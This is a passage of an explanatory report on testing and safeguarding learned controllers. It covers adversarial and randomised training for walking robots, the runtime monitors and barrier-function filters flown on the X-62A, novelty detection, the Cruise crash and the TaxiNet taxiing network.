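| Friction coefficient of the ground | 0.5 to 1.25 |
| Change in speed from a push, every 5 seconds | Up to 0.1 m/s in either direction |
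| Delay before a command takes effect | 0 to 15 milliseconds |
| Stiffness of the motor control | 80 to 120 percent of normal |

The policy usually gets no direct information about these values, so it has to find a way of walking that works throughout the ranges.

This can prepare a robot for conditions nobody listed, because different causes can have the same effect on its joints. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, show this with the robot's equation of motion:

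M·q̈ + C + G + τ_contact = τ_motor + τ_extra

The left side contains the torques that come from accelerating the robot's mass (M·q̈), from its existing motion (C), from gravity (G) and from contact with the ground. Any change to the simulated physics is equivalent to adding some torque τ_extra to the original robot. A heavier body, a sticky joint and a dog lead tangled around a leg all act through this term. A policy that has learned to correct for the extra torques from loads and friction may therefore also cope with the lead.

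A learned controller will probably withstand disturbance torques only if they resemble those in training. In one of Cha and colleagues' simulations, a policy trained with domain randomization succeeded in 94.1 percent of runs within its training ranges. When they widened the ranges by about 10 percent, its success rate fell only modestly, to 89.5 percent.

Designers still have to choose what to vary, and they often choose with a particular machine in mind. For example, *HuMBLE* (2026) randomised joint friction because the ankle of one humanoid robot, Atlas R1, tended to stick. Designers are still making a list, but it is a list of physical quantities, and each one covers many more situations than an entry like "dog lead around leg".

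### A policy trained to cause falls

A robot can withstand millions of random pushes and still have a weakness that random pushes rarely reveal. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, looked for such weaknesses by training a second policy, called the adversary, to make the robot fall as soon as possible. The adversary observes the robot and chooses a disturbance at every step. Its objective is:

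maximise over θ_adv: E[ Σ γᵗ (−aliveₜ + auxₜ) ] − λ ∏ᵢ ‖θᵢ‖

The term "alive" equals 1 until the robot fails, so the adversary loses a point for every step the robot stays up. The auxiliary term, "aux", rewards it for tilting the robot, shaking it or overloading its motors, which guides training before the adversary has caused any falls. The last term multiplies together a measure of the size of the weights in each of the adversary's layers. Penalising this product keeps the disturbances smooth. Without the penalty, the adversary tended to alternate between the strongest disturbances in opposite directions, which is unlikely to happen in practice.

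Shi and colleagues also tried simply rewarding the adversary whenever the walking policy lost reward. The adversary then made the robot walk badly but didn't make it fall.

The disturbances also had to stay within realistic limits, since a force of 10,000 newtons would knock over any 50-kilogram robot and reveal nothing useful. In the first experiment, a simple policy made the robot walk forward on flat ground at 0.4 m/s. The adversary could push the robot's body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis, about a fifth of the robot's weight.

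For comparison, Shi and colleagues ran four standard tests with the same maximum force:

- a constant push of random strength and direction
- a new random push every two seconds
- a push of maximum strength in a random direction every two seconds
- a single random impact lasting 0.2 seconds

None of these caused a fall in 1,000 trials, while the trained adversary made the robot fall every time.

By the 3/n rule, 1,000 trials without a fall put the failure rate below about 0.3 percent for pushes chosen that way. The adversary's success doesn't contradict this, because the adversary could adjust its push at every step to the robot's motion, and random pushes almost never form such a sequence.

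People also had trouble finding the weakness. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to knock over the simulated robot, using joysticks to push it and to change its sideways and turning commands. Only three succeeded, and the robot lasted an average of 4.0 to 11.5 seconds under their attacks. An adversary restricted to five changes a second, with no access to the joint measurements, needed 1.38 seconds. The volunteers might have done better with more time and practice. Still, a robot staying up when developers push it around is weak evidence that it can withstand other disturbances.

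### Disturbances in combination

The next target was a much stronger policy, which a team had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in underground environments. It rarely failed in the field. The adversary could use three kinds of disturbance:

| Disturbance | Limit |
|---|---|
| Misleading commands from the user | 0.5 m/s in any horizontal direction, 0.5 radians per second of turning |
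| Errors in the robot's estimate of its own orientation | 3 degrees |
| Forces on the feet | 15 newtons |

Each disturbance needed at least 0.2 seconds to build up from zero to its limit. The orientation limit was realistic because Shi and colleagues had measured errors of almost 3 degrees while a robot walked across a flat indoor floor.

In simulation, no single kind of disturbance made the robot fall, but any two together did. One pair, commands and orientation errors, also made a real robot fall. As in simulation, it lost its balance when the orientation errors could reach 3 degrees and stayed up when they could reach only 2.

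An engineer who tested each of the three kinds of disturbance separately could have seen the robot pass every test and concluded that it was safe. Testing each pair as well would help only if the tests applied the disturbances in a harmful order, and there are far too many possible sequences to try them all.

A user could accidentally supply half of such a combination, for instance by changing direction abruptly while the robot's estimate of its tilt was wrong. Shi and colleagues consider the risk of such failures in operation "non-negligible". Their experiment doesn't measure that risk, because the adversary timed its attacks to do the most damage.

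The surroundings can also contribute to a fall. On simulated stairs, the adversary first used commands to turn the robot towards an edge, then made it fall. On flat ground, it attacked without turning the robot first.

### Repairing one weakness at a time

Once an adversary has found a weakness, engineers can continue training the walking policy with some of the adversary's disturbances in place of random ones. Shi and colleagues tested this on a policy they had deliberately trained badly, using random pushes that came only from roughly in front or behind.

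The first adversary made this robot fall by pushing it towards one side. After retraining, the robot resisted those pushes much better, but a second adversary made it fall by pushing it towards the other side. Another round of retraining improved its resistance in both directions.

The robot's left and right sides are nearly the same, so an engineer who understood the first fall would expect the mirror-image fall too. Nothing in the training reflected this symmetry, so the network learned mainly about the side the adversary had attacked. Retraining can therefore fix a narrower range of hazards than the designers assume.

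The Subterranean Challenge policy did better. Shi and colleagues retrained it with a 5 percent chance of facing the adversary instead of random disturbances. They then trained new adversaries against it, but these could not make it fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The real robot also withstood the renewed attack while an operator pushed it.

Anyone can confirm a weakness the adversary finds by replaying the disturbance that made the robot fall. If the adversary finds none, the robot may still have a weakness within the limits that the search missed. Each adversary tends to settle on one strategy, and Shi and colleagues say they have no theoretical guarantee of finding every weakness. The 3/n rule doesn't apply, because the adversary doesn't draw disturbances at random. A proof like those for the ACAS Xu networks would rule out failure for every input in the stated set.

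The failed attacks are still meaningful evidence, because the same method had defeated the earlier version of this policy and found the sideways weakness that the researchers built into the simpler policy. A team could test the method further by planting several known weaknesses and counting how many it finds.

Even a perfect search would cover only the disturbances available to the adversary. The Subterranean Challenge policy also receives 208 height measurements of the surrounding ground, which the adversary never altered.

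Too much adversarial training can also make a robot overly cautious. *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) argues that a policy under constant attack learns to move defensively all the time instead of fixing its weak points. The paper's method penalizes the adversary for every step on which it attacks, which encourages it to save its attacks for when the robot is most vulnerable.

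### Seven kinds of change at once

Bai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HORIZON*, tested four-legged robots in simulation under seven kinds of change, first separately and then together. A run counted as a success if the robot stayed up at least 95 percent of the time and followed its speed commands closely enough. One version of the policy was trained on wider ranges for four of the seven kinds (motors, mass, pushes and centre of mass), and another on wider ranges for all seven.

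| What changed in the test | Success after practice on four kinds | Success after practice on all seven |
|---|---|---|
| Motor strength and response | 69.3% | 63.4% |
| Mass | 92.1% | 87.3% |
| Pushes and outside forces | 68.0% | 62.9% |
| Starting position and movement | 92.0% | 99.0% |
| Contact with the ground | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Inertia | 91.0% | 97.8% |
| Centre of mass | 71.1% | 69.0% |
| All seven together | 36.8% | 28.1% |

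The tests deliberately went beyond realistic conditions, so 36.8 percent isn't an estimate of how often the robot would succeed outdoors.

The drop also doesn't prove that the changes make each other worse, because seven independent risks of failure could explain it. Multiplying the seven success rates in the first column, as if the risks were independent, gives about 24 percent, which is lower than the actual result. Shi and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of interaction, because they could not make the robot fall with any one disturbance alone.

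When Bai and colleagues trained simulated robots on the widest ranges of difficult conditions from the start, the robots fell too quickly to learn how to recover, and the resulting policy did much worse in the combined test.

HORIZON widens the range for one kind of change at a time. The policy passes if it stays up at least 85 percent of the time under the new range, follows commands well enough, and performs almost as well as before under the conditions it had already mastered. If it fails, the program reloads the last successful version and tries a smaller step. For example, if a policy could handle a 2-centimetre shift in the robot's centre of mass but failed at 7 centimetres, the program would try 4 next.

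The table also shows that practising on more kinds of change can reduce performance in the hardest test. Bai and colleagues think the three easier kinds took up training that the policy needed for difficult combinations. Practising on only four kinds wasn't always better, though, because when they tested both versions on six other combinations that hadn't guided their selection, each version did better on three.

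They then tried a policy on a real robot with its knees locked, its legs lengthened by 15 centimetres, or an iron ball of 3 or 5 kilograms attached to its body. They report that the policy generalised well to these changes, while one trained with ordinary, narrow randomisation couldn't walk forward on the lengthened legs. HORIZON had trained on computer-generated robots with varied bodies, which probably helped with the longer legs.

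### Behaviour the simulator leaves out

Engineers can't randomise what their simulator can't represent. Real motors have complicated friction, and a gear's response can depend on how it moved before. Many simulators leave these effects out, and some don't let engineers change the softness of the ground during training.

Cha and colleagues tried to get around this by generating the extra torque directly. At the start of each simulated walk, they create a small neural network with random weights. It takes in the robot's state and outputs a disturbance of up to 50 newton-metres at each joint, plus a force of up to 80 newtons on the body. They leave the network untrained and use it to produce a different, complicated pattern of disturbances each time, including patterns that no setting in the simulator could create.

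They tested the method on TOCABI, a humanoid robot that is 180 centimetres tall and weighs about 100 kilograms. In one simulation, they added a spring to every joint and commanded the robot to walk at 0.8 m/s. None of the policies had been trained with these springs.

| Training method | Average speed without springs | Average speed with springs |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0.42 m/s | 0.00 m/s |
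| Simpler random forces | 0.72 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
| Random neural networks | 0.83 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

The new method did best, though the robot still lost more than half its speed. The policy trained with domain randomization already performed poorly without the springs, so this test may exaggerate how much the methods differ in general.

Tests on the real robot supported the same conclusion. On an ordinary laboratory floor, policies from all three methods worked about equally well. The researchers then gave the robot heavier feet and extra batteries and had it walk on a soft gym mat. All three policies trained with domain randomization fell, while all three trained with random neural networks crossed the mat, though three policies per method is a small sample.

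A robot can also estimate an unexpected force while it walks. *ADAPT* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares how a humanoid actually moves with how its motors should have made it move, and attributes the difference to outside forces and errors in the model. The policy receives this estimate as an input, so it can respond without knowing what caused the force. Training applied forces of up to 40 newtons to the torso, and in simulation the policy followed its commands better than an ordinary policy even at 60 newtons. When the real robot held a 4-kilogram weight in one hand, a load outside its training, it leaned the other way to compensate.

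With the settings used on the real robot, the estimate takes about a third of a second to reflect most of a sudden change, and a filter delays it further. It therefore suits steady loads better than sharp knocks.

### Correcting the simulator afterwards

Some developers use data from the real robot to correct the simulator and then retrain the policy. In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, Dao and Fern (2026) describe tying a spring to one leg of a four-legged robot. Under the original policy, the robot drifted up to 2 metres off course in four-second walks and failed completely at one sideways command.

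Dao and Fern recorded less than five minutes of walking with the spring attached. They then trained a small network to add torques in the simulator until the overall distribution of simulated joint movements was similar to the real one. After retraining in the corrected simulator, the robot could follow the sideways command and drifted less than half a metre.

The method needs a robot that can survive the new condition long enough to provide useful data. When Dao and Fern applied it to Digit, a humanoid that fell whenever it tried to walk backwards, they had no recordings of successful backward walking. The corrected simulator didn't reproduce the cause of the falls, and Digit kept falling with the retrained policies.

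### Which failures the training counts

Ovinnikov and colleagues at ANYbotics wanted to stop their robots from hitting their lower legs on steps. They trained a network to predict how much unsafe behaviour would follow from each state, and used its predictions to choose which terrain and disturbances the robot should practise more. Unsafe behaviour included severe tilting, legs folding too close to the body, and thighs or lower legs touching the surroundings.

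On a real staircase, a robot with the standard policy hit its lower legs in 33 of 50 trials. With the new training, it hit them in none, though by the 3/n rule the true rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. Robots also crossed a single raised step 300 times for each training method. Lower-leg collisions occurred in an average of 10.7 of every hundred crossings with the new method, compared with 29.0 for a method that concentrates practice where the robot's performance is changing.

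On the same step, however, the robot scuffed its feet 29.0 times per hundred crossings, compared with 14.3 for the other method. The safety measure didn't include foot contact. Ovinnikov and colleagues suggest that training may have shifted some contact from the lower legs to the feet. That could be a good trade, since a scuffed foot is usually less serious, but nobody had specified how the training program should weigh one against the other.

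### What robustness costs

A robot that expects ice everywhere may take short, careful steps on dry concrete. Cha and colleagues measured this effect by training policies with three sets of ranges for mass and other quantities, then testing them under normal conditions in a different simulator. The mass ranges were 20, 40 and 60 percent either side of normal, and most of the other ranges also widened from one set to the next.

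| Ranges used in training | Typical error in forward speed |
|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.35 m/s |
| Middle | 0.20 m/s |
| Wide | 0.27 m/s |

The narrow ranges did worst, perhaps because the policy depended too much on the simulator it had trained in. The wide ranges made the robot less accurate than the middle ones did, probably because it had learned to be more cautious.

Training a robot to withstand disturbances doesn't always noticeably reduce its performance. When Shi and colleagues retrained the Subterranean Challenge policy with an adversary, its average speed error changed by no more than 0.008 m/s on any of four kinds of terrain. But they used the adversary sparingly and warned that more frequent attacks could make a robot overcautious.

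*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the robot's important properties as accurately as practical and randomising what remains uncertain. For a factory robot on a known floor, the randomised ranges could be quite narrow. A rescue robot needs wider ranges because its developers can't measure the rubble in advance.

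## Monitors and fallback controllers on the X-62A test aircraft

Even after retraining their walking robot, Shi and colleagues couldn't rule out a weakness that the adversaries had missed. A runtime monitor is meant to guard against such weaknesses without engineers having to know them in advance. The US Air Force has relied on one since December 2022 while neural networks fly a fighter aircraft with people on board.

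### Neural networks in an F-16

The X-62A VISTA is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that belongs to the Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Its computers can make it handle like other aircraft, and the school has used it for more than 20 years to test experimental flight controls. In 2022 engineers upgraded it to run learned policies.

The X-62A's main protection is a set of "safety trips" from the 1990s, which were left unchanged. According to The Air Current, the trips monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one of them, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School, said that things still seem to be going wrong for a moment after a trip, then slowly improve.

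*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) lists examples of what the trips can monitor: airspeed, roll rate, g-force, the angle at which the wings meet the air, and how fast the control surfaces move. The limits are tighter than what an ordinary F-16 can handle, which leaves the pilot room to recover. The safety pilot can also disconnect the controller at any time.

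The first flights under learned control took place from 1 to 16 December 2022. In 12 flights, policies manoeuvred against simulated opponents and stayed within the test airspace, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. DARPA (2023), the US defence research agency that ran one of the two programmes involved, reported no major issues but some differences from the simulations.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. In a video quoted in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, an officer says the team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet at 1,200 mph. If 1,200 mph was the closing speed, which seems likely, the aircraft were little more than a second apart. A safety pilot who noticed a mistake at that point would have had almost no time to correct it.

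Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the pilots never took control from the policies in the 21 flights before the dogfights. Edwards Air Force Base says the same of the dogfights themselves. By the 3/n rule, 21 flights without a takeover are compatible with needing one in as many as one flight in seven. Engineers also kept changing the policies between flights, so the 21 flights were not repeated tests of the same policy. Both statements cover only takeovers by pilots, not how often a safety trip disconnected a policy automatically.

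The policies were partly prepared for the limits. The early simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure, but the team added them before the live flights.

The trips can supervise any controller because they don't depend on what is inside it. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*, which an Air Force test pilot wrote in 2025, describes a later project that trained a different type of network and flew it within six months. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the trips let engineers change a policy after a flight and fly the new version within hours.

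In April 2026, policies flying the X-62A intercepted a live T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights, locating it with the aircraft's infrared sensor instead of simulated target data (Lockheed Martin, *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept*, 2026). *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler) reports that the school also tested extra safety rules that month, meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user. The next upgrade will add a radar.

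### The Simplex architecture

Engineers call this general arrangement Simplex. The computer scientist Lui Sha argued for it in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). One of his examples was the Boeing 777, which had sophisticated new control software and simpler control laws, based on the older 747's, as a backup.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe a version for learned controllers. It works like this:

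1. The learned controller, which nobody has verified, proposes an action.
2. The monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep the system safe after that action.
3. If it could, the switch lets the action through. Otherwise it passes control to the fallback.
4. The fallback brings the system to a condition in which it can safely remain.

Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the fallback, all of which can be far simpler than the learned controller. They also need a rule for returning control to the learned controller. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish systems that return control as soon as the danger has passed from "latched" ones, which wait until a further condition is met. Returning control quickly interrupts the mission less, but the system may switch back and forth many times.

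Ordinary F-16s already have a Simplex-like system in which the untrusted controller is the human pilot. Pilots can pass out or become disoriented in hard turns, and flying into the ground is the leading cause of F-16 deaths. The system automatically compares the aircraft's path with the terrain, and if it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

### When the switch has to happen

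Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph) towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback is to brake at 5 m/s². The stopping distance is:

v² ÷ 2a = 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres

A monitor that switches when the obstacle is 40 metres away switches too late. If the brakes take 0.4 seconds to respond, the car travels 8 metres before it starts to slow and hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s.

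The monitor also has to allow for what the learned controller might do before the next check. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, up to half a second can pass between one check and the start of braking. In the worst case, the learned controller accelerates the car from 20 m/s at 2 m/s² throughout that time. The car covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s, then needs another 44.1 metres to stop, so the monitor has to switch controllers at least 54.4 metres from the obstacle. At 10 m/s, the same calculation gives 17.4 metres.

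These distances mark the edge of the recoverable set, which contains every state from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. A car 30 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s has not hit anything, but it is outside the recoverable set because braking can no longer prevent a collision. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is still at the minimum permitted distance from another but closing too fast to avoid it. A monitor that checks only whether the system has broken a limit will miss such states.

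For an aircraft, nobody can write down the recoverable set as easily. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, have a computer work it out during the flight by simulating the fallback from the current state x:

H(x) = min [ smallest h(φ(t, x)) for t from 0 to T, h_b(φ(T, x)) ]

Here φ(t, x) is the state the aircraft would reach t seconds after starting the fallback. The function h measures the margin to the nearest limit and becomes negative when the aircraft breaks one. The function h_b is positive if the aircraft ends the T seconds in a condition it can maintain indefinitely. If H(x) is zero or more, state x is recoverable.

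### Adjusting a command instead of replacing it

Switching to full braking at 54 metres would be unpleasant if the learned controller was about to brake gently. A control barrier function allows a smoother response. Like the barrier certificates that Samari and colleagues review, it gives each state a number, but engineers use that number to correct the controller's actions while the system runs.

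For the car, a suitable function is the distance left over after braking to a stop:

h = d − v² ÷ 2a

The filter requires that h never fall faster than a rate proportional to h itself, so that h can approach zero but not cross it. Hobbs and colleagues give the general form:

minimise ‖u_requested − u‖² subject to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

The filter sends the action u that meets the condition and is closest to the requested one. If there are several limits, each has its own condition. For the car, with α(h) = 0.5h and no delays, the condition becomes an upper limit on acceleration, u ≤ a(0.5h ÷ v − 1). The table shows the result when the car travels at 20 m/s and the learned controller requests an acceleration of 2 m/s².

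| Distance to obstacle | h | Highest permitted acceleration | What the filter sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | +2.5 m/s² | +2 m/s² (unchanged) |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 | 0 |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

If the learned controller had already been braking at 3 m/s² at 60 metres, the filter would have left it alone.

### A filter on the X-62A

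Singletary and colleagues flew a related system, called Guardrails, on the X-62A in September 2024. The calculation above needs the slope of h, which takes too much computing when h comes from a simulated manoeuvre. Guardrails therefore blends the pilot's command with the fallback's:

u = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command

λ = e^(−βH)

Far inside the recoverable set, H is large and λ is close to zero, so the pilot has full control. λ rises to 1 at the edge, where the fallback has full control, and the constant β sets how early this change begins. Guardrails computes a correction quickly, but not the smallest possible one.

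The fallback was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. Its radius is v² ÷ (g tan φ), where v is the speed, g is gravitational acceleration and φ is the bank angle. At 250 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank, the radius is about 3.7 kilometres, so an aircraft flying directly toward the edge of its permitted airspace would have to start turning farther away than that. Banking more steeply tightens the turn but increases the g-force. In one flight, Guardrails banked the aircraft to 75 degrees, at which a level turn needs 3.9 g, just under that test's 4 g limit.

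The pilot was told to try to break the limits. Over five flights and 14 tests, Guardrails kept the aircraft above its altitude floor, below its ceiling and inside the boundary. In one altitude test, the aircraft stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot pushed against both limits. Some tests challenged more than one limit at once, for example by having the pilot dive towards the floor while flying at the boundary.

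The measured g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. The guardrails limited only the commanded g-force, and the real aircraft's response was more complicated than the simplified model's. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. A stronger correction would have reduced this, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control.

During some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. Guardrails had no rule against this because the model left out changes in airspeed. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack. The designers no longer need to list what might confuse the controller, but they still need a much shorter list of the ways the aircraft can get into danger.

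A human pilot flew the aircraft in all of these tests. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a similar filter around a neural network, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. The flights are therefore good evidence that such a filter can work on a real fighter, but weaker evidence about how it would perform with a learned policy, which might push against the limits in ways no pilot would.

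### What the monitor depends on

This kind of monitor doesn't need a list of unusual inputs. If the car is at 54 metres and 20 m/s, the fallback has to brake whether glare, a OneWheel or a software bug caused the learned controller's error. The dose limit in GlucOS works for the same reason.

The monitor needs an accurate estimate of the state. On the X-62A, instruments measure speed, g-force and attitude directly, and engineers have decades of experience with the instruments' errors. A car's monitor needs the distance to the nearest person, which usually comes from a learned perception model. If that model misses the person, d is the distance to something further away, so h is large and the filter lets the car accelerate.

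Khan and colleagues note that even ordinary sensors give noisy, biased or delayed readings, and that the errors carry over into predictions and actions. Designers can allow for a known error. If the measured distance may be 5 metres too long, the car in the example has to switch at 59.4 metres instead of 54.4. Designers can't make this kind of adjustment for a pedestrian the software hasn't detected. Zheng and colleagues want perception components to report "unknown" when a result is uncertain, so that later stages don't treat it as fact.

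The monitor's model of the physics also has to be right. On a wet road where the brakes can slow the car at only 2.5 m/s², the car needs about 98 metres to stop. If the monitor's model still used 5 m/s², it would switch at 54.4 metres, and the car would hit the obstacle at almost 15 m/s. Designers can assume the worst road instead, but on dry days the car would then brake for obstacles that it could safely have driven closer to.

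A computer has to be able to check the boundary in time. "Stay above 18,700 feet" is easier to check than "don't alarm the cyclist" or "obey the officer", the rule that mattered in Waymo's collision of May 2026.

The fallback has to be safe where it is used. A level turn is safe at 20,000 feet in empty test airspace, but might not be in a valley or in crowded airspace. The X-62A's last fallback is a person, as it was in the Uber car that crashed in Tempe. But the X-62A's safety pilots are trained test pilots who supervise short, planned tests, and the trips stabilise the aircraft before handing it over to them. Uber's operator had spent months on the same route and got no warning until 0.2 seconds before the impact.

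A human fallback can still fail when needed. Hobbs and colleagues used STPA to analyse a hypothetical test in which a neural network flies in formation with another aircraft. They list common causes of trouble, including the loss of satellite positioning, which could mislead the monitor and the network at once, and a pilot passing out from high g-forces. In the second case, a hard manoeuvre by the network would disable the pilot who was meant to take over. Separate g-limits protect well against this because they act before the pilot is in trouble.

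If another aircraft came close, the safety pilot was to take control until that aircraft was far enough away. In conditions that the team had not foreseen, the pilots of both aircraft were to take over and end the test. The analysis assumed that the pilots or the ground crew would notice such conditions. That is reasonable for a daytime test in clear weather with people watching from a control room, but a robotaxi fleet cannot give every car that much attention.

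### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor raises an alarm when the inputs look unlike the training data. It could detect unreliable state estimates, which a check against the recoverable set cannot do.

Dietterich describes two main ways to score how new an input is. One is its distance from the most similar training example:

score(x) = smallest d(x, xᵢ) over all training examples xᵢ

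The other uses a probability model P fitted to the training data:

score(x) = −log P(x)

With the second method, an input scores 6.9 points higher than another if the model rates it a thousand times less likely. With either method, engineers have to choose the score above which the system treats an input as unfamiliar. Lowering this threshold catches more new inputs but causes more false alarms.

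Liang, Li and Srikant measured this trade-off in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2018). They trained a network on one collection of small photographs and tested it on images from another. A simple detector flagged an image as new when the network's confidence was low. With the threshold set so that 5 percent of familiar images caused a false alarm, this detector missed 34.7 percent of the new images, while their improved method missed 4.3 percent.

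Newer detectors are better, partly because models trained on much larger and more varied data learn features that separate more kinds of object. Dietterich expects that a OneWheel would still be new to such a model, but that the model would represent it well enough to distinguish it from familiar objects. He also says that no method is guaranteed to detect all novelty.

A monitor with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would be useless on the road, because a car that checks ten images a second would raise about 1,800 false alarms an hour. Designers could require five unfamiliar images in a row before an alarm, which would remove most isolated errors, but a car moving at 20 m/s travels 10 metres in that half second. The requirement also wouldn't prevent false alarms from a harmless oddity that stays in view, such as a sticker on the lens.

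Novelty is an unreliable sign of danger. A bus with a strange advertisement on its side is new to a self-driving car but needs no special response, while a child running into the road is dangerous but appears in every training set. The ACAS Xu networks steered aircraft into collisions at speeds and directions well within the range they had been trained on, so even a perfect novelty detector would not have flagged those inputs.

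Policies can also behave unexpectedly when the input looks normal. The Aviationist (2026) reports that, in another series of X-62A flights, students at the Test Pilot School gave Lockheed Martin feedback on software that checks how closely a policy's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. DARPA found in 2022 that some difference is normal, so this method also needs a threshold.

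Near misses are a more direct sign of danger. A car can record each time it comes too close to something or has to brake hard. But Dietterich points out that a car may pass a pedestrian at the required 2 metres only because the pedestrian jumped out of the way, in which case it would record nothing wrong. To count this as a near miss, the software would have to estimate what would have happened if the pedestrian had kept walking. Dietterich proposes this as a research topic.

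### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but ran over her, then stopped. A moment later it drove forward again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at roughly 7 mph.

The car's fallback was to pull over. Cruise's software was designed to respond to a collision according to its type. It detected the collision but, as Cruise told NHTSA, classified it as a side impact. A car that can still drive after a side impact should often move out of traffic, but it should stay where it is if a person is underneath.

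Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate. Exponent found that the woman's feet and lower legs were visible to one of the car's cameras from the impact until the final stop. The software detected her legs briefly but didn't classify or track them. It therefore estimated that nothing was under the car and chose a manoeuvre that would have been safe if that were true. Both the choice of fallback and the manoeuvre relied on the perception system that had just lost track of her.

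A more accurate novelty detector might have helped, since a person under the car was surely rare in the training data. But it would only have detected that something was wrong. If the car had still responded by pulling over, the result would have been the same.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars and updated the software so that they would stay still after a similar collision. It estimated that before the update, such a crash with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had covered roughly 5 million miles without a driver, so the company was unlikely to learn about this hazard from driving alone.

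Stopping isn't always safe. The X-62A can't stop in flight, and a car that stops on a railway crossing or in a fast lane puts its passengers in danger. Waymo's cars blocked streets during the San Francisco power cut while they waited for human confirmation.

One possible rule is that after any impact, the car may move only if its software can identify what it hit and locate that object or person now. This rule would probably have kept the Cruise car still, because the software was not tracking anyone. The designers would not need to have imagined a pedestrian thrown from another car. However, cars would sometimes block a lane after hitting a traffic cone or a plastic bag, until a remote worker had looked at the camera images.

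## Controllers that take camera images and spoken instructions

The ACAS Xu networks take five numbers with stated ranges, so engineers could define "every input" before trying to prove anything about it. Nobody has a comparable definition for the pictures a camera might take or the requests a household robot might get.

### Following a painted line

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing network that helps an aircraft follow the centreline of a taxiway or runway. It receives pictures from a camera on the aircraft. As *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains, it outputs two estimates: how many metres the aircraft is from the line, and how many degrees its heading is off. A simple formula turns them into a steering angle:

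φ = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂

Here p̂ is the estimated distance from the line, θ̂ is the estimated heading error and φ is the steering angle. Positive values mean right. An aircraft 5 metres to the right of the line and pointing straight ahead should therefore steer 3.7 degrees to the left.

One version of TaxiNet shrinks each picture to a grey image of 16 by 8 pixels. If each pixel can have 256 shades, there are 256¹²⁸, or about 10³⁰⁸, possible images. Almost all of them look like static, for which no steering angle is right or wrong. A useful proof has to cover only images that could really occur, but nobody has a mathematical definition of "looks like a runway".

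Many researchers avoid this problem by starting from a real image and letting each pixel change slightly. This covers camera noise but not shadows or skid marks, which change some pixels a lot and leave the rest unchanged. *Science of Safe AI* likewise criticizes such tests for leaving out rain, fog and physical changes to the scene.

### Shadows and side markings

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, varied the scene instead of the pixels. They chose the aircraft's starting position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day, and a flight simulator generated the camera images. The aircraft had to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there until the end of a 30-second run. It succeeded in 55.2 percent of more than 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9.1 percent.

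When the researchers repeated failed runs with the aircraft's true position in place of TaxiNet's estimates, every run succeeded, so the network's estimates had caused the failures. TaxiNet did badly in dim early-morning light and at an intersection where another runway interrupted the markings. It was also erratic on clear afternoons. The researchers suspected that the cause was the aircraft's own shadow, which moved across the picture after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic behaviour disappeared.

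Retraining on more varied conditions raised the success rate to 82 percent and made performance consistent through the day, but it didn't fix the problem at the intersection. Training with extra emphasis on the intersection and the start of the runway raised the rate to 86 percent, but the aircraft still usually strayed several metres at the intersection and did worse along the rest of the runway. When the researchers instead added intersection images to the training data of the network that had reached 82 percent, its success rate fell to 73 percent. The network was a prototype that Boeing didn't intend to deploy.

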